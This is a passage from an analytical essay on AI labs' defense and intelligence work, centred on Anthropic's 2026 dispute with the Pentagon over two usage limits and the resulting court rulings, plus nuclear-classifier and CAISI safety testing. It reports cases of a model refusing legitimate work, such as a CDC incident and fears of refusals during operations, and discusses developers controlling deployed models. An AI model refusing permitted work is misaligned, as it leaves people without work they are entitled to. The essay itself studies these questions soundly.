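Anthropic began with intelligence analysis. In 2024 it offered two Claude models through Amazon Web Services' marketplace for US intelligence agencies. It also wrote exceptions to its usual rules that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence work, such as finding human traffickers, exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military action. It argued that early warnings could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

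That November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, hosted on Amazon's cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) explained that the system could handle information classified up to secret, one level below top secret. Claude would look for patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions, but the officials would keep the authority to decide.

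The reasons in this announcement were mostly about efficiency. In a commercial pitch that would work equally well for a bank, Palantir's chief technology officer boasted that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and said Palantir was now offering the government the same advantage.

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their uses. The models refuse less often when they handle classified material, though Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. An ordinary model might refuse a legitimate request just because a document is secret, so Anthropic could reduce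 refusals without loosening its rules. With fewer refusals, though, Anthropic relies more on its contracts and on the agencies to prevent misuse.

The following month, Anthropic received its own $200 million agreement to build prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data and to help officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI. It justified the work by arguing that democracies must keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that using AI to defend democracies had "existential importance", and that Anthropic had "therefore" offered its models to the military and intelligence agencies. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Amodei derives a duty to supply these agencies from the duty to keep democracies in the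 lead, and does not claim that his company owes the country a debt.

Anthropic has always set conditions for supplying these agencies. According to the March 2026 version of its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, it considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. An agency's democratic accountability is part of the reason for serving it, but Anthropic decides whether the agency is accountable enough. The policy still forbids some uses, including domestic surveillance.

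In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to relax some limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude Gov. The department would be able to use it to conduct cyber operations with a human involved, make recommendations about foreign intelligence instead of only analyzing it, and create material for war games and military training. Anthropic did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

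Anthropic was also criticized for selling through Palantir. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Palantir's software to track migrants, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* argued that Anthropic's products could end up strengthening autocracy at home. The article does not report that the agency used Claude. Still, a lab that sells through a contractor has to worry about the contractor's work for other customers.

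### Meta's exception for the United States

Meta normally forbids people from using Llama for military, warfare or espionage projects, but made an exception for the US government in November 2024, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Because Llama's weights were already free to download, Meta mainly gave permission, and other companies built the products. Clegg wrote that Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could repair planes faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organizations, was doing work much closer to fighting, adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

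Clegg said the countries using the technology were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully for military purposes. This position is closer to a duty to defer than OpenAI's, which required every use to follow OpenAI's policies. But Meta still chose which governments qualified for the exception, and it extended access to some allies in 2025.

Clegg's reasons combined the debt to America with Meta's interest in setting a global standard. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's new definition of open-source AI, and suggested this was probably why Clegg wrote that the government's use of Llama would help establish American open-source standards. If the Pentagon treated Llama as the American open-source standard, Meta would gain support for its own definition. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) also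 described a project with Anduril to make wearable devices that improve soldiers' perception and decision-making. Meta hoped the devices would help maintain America's technological edge.

### Google, xAI and the Pentagon's chatbot

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, known as the CDAO, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, in addition to the one it already had with OpenAI. Each was worth up to $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and ordinary administration (CDAO, 2025). It described its approach as "commercial-first", which means adapting products that companies already sell.

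The inclusion of xAI was a surprise. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently promoted Nazi ideology. According to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI* (2025), xAI also planned to make Grok available to federal agencies more widely, which would give a young company with a damaged reputation a respected customer.

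Google's largest publicly known role began on December 9, 2025, when the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the platform would help make the force more lethal. Google's own examples were mostly office work, such as summarizing policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists, though they also included risk assessments for operational planning. The platform was for unclassified work, and Google promised not to train its public models on the department's data. Those conditions protect the department's information but don't limit how the military may use Gemini's answers.

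Google had revised its AI principles in February, in a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. It could probably have supplied most of GenAI.mil under the old principles, because when it renounced weapons work in 2018, it said it would continue to help militaries with cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Google's early work under the new principles was therefore milder than they allow, and it is little evidence of whether Google would now build a weapon. The revision matters more for what the department might request next.

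### What the money shows about motive

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. A $200 million contract is about 1 percent of that:

$200 million ÷ $20,000 million = 0.01

Even this overstates what OpenAI received. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 when it signed. The total was still about $2 million, or 0.01 percent of $20 billion, at the end of March 2026, by which time the agreement had been extended by a year to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. HigherGov also lists an initial $1,999,998 for Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI got more from a $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, which attracted far less attention and is listed in HigherGov's *Other Transaction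 Agreement HB00012690001*.

OpenAI probably didn't change its policies mainly for this income. The same ceiling would have mattered more to Anthropic or xAI, which had less revenue, but the money actually committed was small for any frontier lab.

That does not mean OpenAI acted out of duty, because a small contract can lead to larger ones. Breaking Defense thought OpenAI was clearly anticipating these when it launched a government initiative around the award. A small contract can also reassure large corporate clients, which often treat sensitive government work as a sign that they can trust a supplier, according to a 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis.

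The labs have also given up revenue for access. In August 2025, the government's central purchasing agency announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI later waived a license fee that is normally $15 per user per month, and halved its usage charges. It said more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. At the normal price, a million licenses would cost $180 million a year, nearly as much as the Pentagon ceiling. Most agencies wouldn't have bought that many at full price, so OpenAI gave up less than this.

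Cheap access could be a public service, but it is also a common way to win customers and lock them in. Once employees have learned to use one company's chatbot and their agency has connected the chatbot to its records, switching becomes expensive.

The comparison with revenue also leaves out goodwill and influence. While seeking defense work, OpenAI was asking the same government for faster permits, looser copyright rules and relief from state laws. A favorable copyright ruling could be worth far more to OpenAI than $200 million. Companies that help an agency try out AI also get to advise it on responsible use. Under its agreement, Anthropic would exchange technical findings with the department to speed up "responsible AI adoption". Anthropic's advice may be good, but giving it lets the company help shape the standards that it and its competitors will have to meet.

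Most of these deals were consistent with both duty and commercial interest, so the deals alone can't show which one motivated the companies. A lab's behavior when the two conflict is better evidence. A lab that believed strongly in a duty to supply the military would keep doing so at a lasting loss, while one that cared only about revenue would accept whatever terms kept the customer. Anthropic did neither in early 2026, when it risked its government business to keep two usage restrictions.

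### How staff reacted

Some OpenAI employees objected to the Anduril partnership on an internal forum, the Washington Post reported in December 2024. They asked how the company could keep Anduril from using the technology against aircraft with people on board. One thought OpenAI was playing down the implications of doing business with a weapons manufacturer. Executives replied that the work covered only defensive systems. Other employees supported the deal, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

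By May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the staff, had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with militaries. The signers were particularly concerned about reports of Google's work for the Israeli military. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and won its Pentagon award that summer. In 2018, by contrast, a much larger protest had persuaded Google to leave Project Maven.

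Employees may have had less influence because the labs now took the same position on military work. An engineer who left OpenAI over such work in 2025 couldn't avoid it by joining Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Some people may also have changed their minds about whether the work was wrong. Khlaaf's and Suchman's criticisms came from outside the company, where objecting carries less risk to a career.

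By early 2026, many workers were defending limits on military use instead of asking their employers to refuse it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported that tech workers rallied behind Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same stand. These workers were supporting a defense supplier, since Anthropic was still selling to the military when the dispute began.

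Anthropic had been the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, but the Pentagon moved to cut it off that February. OpenAI, whose government work had been mostly unclassified, agreed to supply models for classified operations, and xAI reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems. According to Fortune (2026), Altman announced OpenAI's agreement publicly only a few hours after telling staff that one was emerging.

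## Who decides how the state may use a lab's model?

The fullest test so far of the duty to defer is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic was willing to supply the military but kept two usage restrictions, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The dispute led to a government-wide ban, a threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and two court rulings with opposite results.

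### How the negotiations failed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, gives the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two restrictions had applied for as long as the department had used Claude, and the department still granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing them.

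In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services by ordering officials to include an "any lawful use" clause.

Amodei exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. On surveillance, he repeated his January essay's point about outdated law and added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill people. He said the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the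 department's operational expertise. But Anthropic also objected that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met him on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

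### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. Lin later pointed out that using it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, whereas the designation meant that it was a danger. A government that really suspected a company of sabotage would hardly force it to keep supplying the product, even if an official could argue that a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, since an army has most to fear from losing the products it depends on most.

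An order under the act would have had a better claim to deference than a demand in a negotiation, because Congress passed the act and Anthropic could have asked a court to review the order. It is less clear what the government could have ordered under the act. An order to deliver the existing model without two contract terms might look like an ordinary defense order, but an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would make Anthropic's engineers build something the company had chosen not to make. The government issued neither order, so no court had to decide.

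Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access Hegseth wanted.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. He said the department would move to "a better and more patriotic service," using the language of the service argument against a company that already supplied the military.

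Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 gave the government's reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also faulted the company for arguing its case in the press. Two days later he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of its designation as a supply chain risk the same day.

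More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic in September.

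### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, lets a company challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic's other suit went to Lin in California.

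Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the bans while the case continued. The Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude and lawfully change suppliers. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. The law he relied on lets him keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems, but it does not let him order every defense contractor to boycott a company.

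By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust was based mainly on the company's criticism.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict" and what it called a relatively contained financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach," while Judge Neomi Rao asked what basis the court had for second-guessing Hegseth, according to WPXI's *Appeals court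 judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*. On September 25, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented.

Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

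| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive required? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The government-wide ban and the boycott are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contract work |

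Both rulings can stand because one law refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. Henderson thought both laws required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

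The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The accounts concern different orders, but Hegseth made both designations on March 3 after the same negotiations. Lin's account is more convincing for the boycott and the government-wide ban, because the Pentagon could have removed an unreliable model from its own systems without either. The contract dispute alone could plausibly have led to the narrower exclusion.

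Some of the evidence for that exclusion is thin. According to Steptoe, the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had given up its claim about changes to Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of almost any AI developer.

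Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

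The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Lin's permanent injunction still protects the company's other government business.

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on the night of the ban. Altman wrote on X that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These sound like the two limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and defined the limits largely by existing law and policy. For example, OpenAI's models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes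 would not loosen the limits.

Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater," according to a leaked memo that Lin's order describes. Other critics thought the deal's limits on surveillance were too loose. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI and the department added language against deliberately surveilling Americans, including with commercially bought personal data.

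OpenAI also kept technical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared employees involved. This may give OpenAI more practical control over a particular use than Anthropic had, because OpenAI's software could block a request, while Anthropic could not see requests at all. If Hegseth's main worry was that a supplier might interfere during an operation, Anthropic's contractual limits should have worried him less than OpenAI's technical controls.

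xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for its own classified work, Axios reported that February. Hegseth's January memorandum makes the standard a condition for every AI supplier, so a lab that wants defense contracts now has to put any limits of its own somewhere else, such as in the model's training or in the software around it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that risky too, since the court treated built-in restrictions as a possible reason to exclude a supplier.

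Before Hegseth's deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

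### The case for deference

Voters can remove a president, and their representatives can impeach a defense secretary or cut his budget, but voters cannot remove the chief executive of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit before the court's September ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said much the same in April, writing that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

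This argument doesn't require officials to be wiser than executives. Amodei may well have better judgment about AI than Hegseth, but nobody elected him, and his successor might have worse judgment. Many people like the limits he chose, but they might object to an executive who forbade the military to use his lab's model to defend a country he disliked. Anyone who thinks labs should have this power has to accept that both kinds of executive would have it.

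Answering questions on X after OpenAI's announcement, Altman said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. He said he would also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

Hegseth called the supplier's power a "veto." Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted one, saying its exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A fixed contract term does differ from a say in each operation, because commanders know about it in advance and can plan around it. But Michael told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility,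 but it would give the company more power over events than a rigid limit would, because a commander would have to wait for its permission in the middle of a crisis.

Restrictions trained into the model raise a separate problem because the model can refuse on the spot, whereas a contract term leaves the decision to the soldier, with a possible lawsuit later. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, said that such a failure during active operations could put service members' lives at risk. Lawfare, a legal publication that thought the designation went beyond the law, agreed that Claude raised some genuine concerns about reliability from the government's point of view. According to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026), the Trump-aligned think tank that urged the full court not to rehear the case also cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier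 AI. If a developer says its models can behave unpredictably, a customer can reasonably take that into account.

That concern is a clearer reason for careful testing than for a ban. According to Lin, the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. The department could also require every supplier to disclose which tasks its models are trained to refuse. Neither measure would single out a company for openly asking for a contract term.

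### The case for refusal

A seller can normally decline a buyer's terms, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) made a free-market version of this case in a brief for Anthropic, arguing that the government's actions imposed unconstitutional conditions and would destabilize markets. Karp's view that no company should have to work for the government supports part of this argument, since elected officials can still pursue the same policy with someone else when a company turns down a contract. By that standard, it was acceptable for Amodei to offer to help the department replace Claude, but Hegseth should not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply it.

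The Pentagon could have taken the offer, but as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* remarks, the department did not simply wind down its relationship with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, but she found it unlawful for the department to try to punish Anthropic well beyond the contract.

This defense of refusal depends on competition. In February the Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours, so Anthropic's refusal affected who supplied the military more than what the military could do. If only one lab had a capable enough model, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, like the corporation's in Torenberg's story about the atomic bomb. The employees who wanted every lab to set the same limits were, in effect, asking for limits that the Pentagon could not escape by changing suppliers. Such limits would have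 been far more effective, but they would also have strengthened the objection that unelected companies were setting military policy.

Anthropic also knows more than the department about how Claude fails, which is a good reason to listen to it about autonomous weapons, just as an air force should listen when an engine maker says its engine will fail at high altitude. The engine maker can refuse to certify the engine for such flights, but it can't normally ground the air force's planes. The department knows more about combat, and it might reasonably accept an unreliable weapon if the alternative were worse. The argument from expertise is also weaker for mass surveillance, which would be most dangerous if Claude were very good at it.

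The president and the defense secretary share democratic authority with Congress, which wrote the supply chain laws and attached conditions to them. Under the law at issue in California, Hegseth had to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees with his reasons. The record does not show which less intrusive measures he considered. The D.C. Circuit found procedural failures under the other law too, but called them harmless. A company that asks a court to enforce such conditions is still deferring to elected government, because it accepts the legislature's rules and the judges' reading of them.

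The courts can also require a company to yield to the state. If the September ruling stands, Anthropic owes it the same respect as the August one. It may keep criticizing the exclusion, but it can't claim that only the court that agreed with it has authority to interpret the Constitution.

### A use that no legislature foresaw

Suppose an intelligence agency buys phone location records, browsing histories and purchase records on millions of Americans from commercial data brokers. A model can now combine these records into a profile of each person's movements, friends and politics. Assume the law allows this only because legislators didn't foresee it when they wrote the law, since no agency then had enough analysts to read so much data. Amodei described a danger of this kind in his February statement.

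Congress never decided to allow this program, so a lab that helped with it would be deferring only to the officials who want to use the tool. When legislators have debated a practice and permitted it, a company that refuses to help is setting its own judgment against theirs. An official who believes in deference would reply that the program is legal, that voters can punish the government for it, and that Congress can ban it. But voters can't punish the government for a program they don't know about, and this one would probably be secret.

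The official could still reply that governments constantly do things no statute foresaw, and that most of them are harmless or useful. Suppose a lab refused to let the tax authority use its model to search bank records for fraud, arguing that legislators never imagined a machine could search so many. Its executives might sincerely believe this, or they might be using it as an excuse because they dislike taxes. A rule that let labs refuse any use the law didn't foresee would let them refuse almost every new use of AI.

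A lab therefore needs more than a gap in the law to justify refusing. The surveillance program would use the gap to get around a protection that people already have. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and for most of American history the cost of watching people also protected them. The program would also weaken voters' ability to remove the officials behind it, because the agency could identify those officials' opponents. The tax search does neither if the authority already has a legal right to examine the records and taxpayers can challenge its findings. People will disagree about cases in between, but a lab that had to give reasons of this kind couldn't refuse a request just because its executives disliked it.

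A lab could also leave the final decision to Congress. Its contract could forbid the use until legislators had expressly considered it, and the lab could tell the relevant committees about the gap in the law. If Congress then authorized the program and the courts upheld it, the lab could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up. It could still decline to take part, as any seller could, but it would have to admit that it disagreed with a democratic decision. Amodei's argument about outdated law supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one.

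OpenAI's original terms would have handled the case badly. They tied permitted use to the law as it stood at signing, which protects against officials who later loosen the law but not against a use it already fails to cover. The added language on commercial data covers this example because critics happened to notice the problem in time, but contracts may not cover the next unforeseen use.

The weapons restriction differs somewhat because the Defense Department has long had a policy on human judgment in autonomous weapons. But a defense secretary can change that policy without a vote in Congress, so a lab that relies on it is trusting the same official whose power the contract is supposed to limit.

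### When the government breaks democratic norms

An elected government keeps its authority only if citizens can criticize officials, courts can stop them, and voters can replace them at the next election. Lin's finding of retaliation therefore matters for the duty to defer, because a government that punishes a supplier for explaining in public how the military wants to use AI damages the debate through which voters would judge that use. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her that the government's actions would discourage open discussion among the people who best understand the technology.

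A company could too easily claim that democracy had failed whenever an order hurt its business. One unlawful act doesn't cancel a government's authority over everything else, so Anthropic still owed its taxes on February 28. It makes more sense to ask whether the institutions that could correct a particular order are still working, and how much harm the order could do before they acted.

In 2026 the checks on the president were partly working. The administration appealed Lin's injunction instead of openly defying it, and voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November. But the United States had gone to war with Iran without congressional approval, and the D.C. Circuit then cited an active military conflict as a reason not to interfere with the Pentagon. If a president can start a war alone and courts defer to him because of it, the courts are a weaker check when a lab most needs one.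 This gives a lab reason to be more skeptical of claims of emergency, but not to ignore a court's ruling.

The duty to supply also weakens sooner than the duty to defer. A lab that suspects an agency of abusing its model can stop selling to that agency on fairly little evidence, because it would only be giving up a customer. Disobeying a valid law would require a far more serious breakdown of democratic government. Anthropic never had to disobey one, since it could decline a contract term, offer to help with the transition and sue. If the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, the company could not have left, and Amodei would have had to choose between providing Claude without the two limits and defying the order. He has not said which he would have done.

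## Does national security work make a lab's AI safer?

National security agencies know more than any company about weapons and foreign spies, so working with them could help a lab make its AI safer. The same agencies may want secrecy, fewer refusals and faster deployment, which could make the AI less safe. The best evidence of a benefit comes from government testing, which a lab can take part in without a military contract. There is also good evidence that the Pentagon pressed a lab to loosen its limits, and that models behave erratically in simulated crises. Claims that defense work protects model weights from theft, or drives cautious staff away, are mostly conjecture.

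### Testing with classified knowledge

A company can't easily find out whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the facts it needs to judge the model's answers are secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read.

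Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The agency couldn't share its secrets and the company couldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, which made 96.2 percent of its labels correct.

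Those figures imply that most of the test prompts were about weapons. If *p* is the share that were, then the classifier's errors, 3.8 percent of all prompts, were the 5.2 percent of weapons queries it missed:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a test of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless prompts on average could still flag none of those 80. In real use, nearly every conversation is harmless, so small false-alarm rates matter more. If 10 conversations in 100,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real cases.

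When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it got false alarms because events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reported these results itself, although the NNSA checked the test labels. The results are still good evidence of a benefit, since no company could have written the agency's list alone. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

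The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for a wider range of dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments.

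The number of evaluations measures how active CAISI is, but not how much safer the models became. The announcement said the agreements encourage voluntary improvements, but gave no example of a model that a developer had fixed or held back as a result.

A lab can take part in government testing without selling anything to the military. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes, almost a year before either had a Pentagon agreement. The NNSA partnership is harder to separate from sales. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partners had also been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. The prospect of such sales gives a lab an extra reason to open its models to the agency, and gives the agency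 an extra reason to spend a year testing them. Sales may therefore have helped the partnership, but the case for testing doesn't depend on them.

Officials also learn about AI from testing. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's work, and CAISI convenes experts from several agencies on AI's national security risks. It is less clear that their knowledge changes policy. In February 2026, a year and a half after the first agreements, Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". CAISI's evaluations are also meant to show the government how the United States compares with its competitors, so an official who reads one might see a need for stronger safeguards or for a better American model.

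### Would the government protect model weights?

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises argued that private labs can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Anthropic partly agrees. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights. The report's highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably take help from the national security community.

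This is a reason to want the government's help, but it doesn't show that a defense contract brings that help. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), the best account of how security improved at one lab, instead credits Anthropic's own safety policy with prompting a company-wide effort to improve security. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the policy's latest revision. One of the main measures was a limit on how much data can leave the company's systems in a given time. Model weights are very large files, so such a limit makes stealing them slower and easier to notice.

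Defense work would make a lab's model weights much safer only if the lab applied the stricter security rules for that work everywhere it kept the weights. Anthropic got a top secret facility clearance, but a clearance mainly protects the government's secrets, and a spy who wanted Claude's weights could look for a copy in an ordinary commercial data center.

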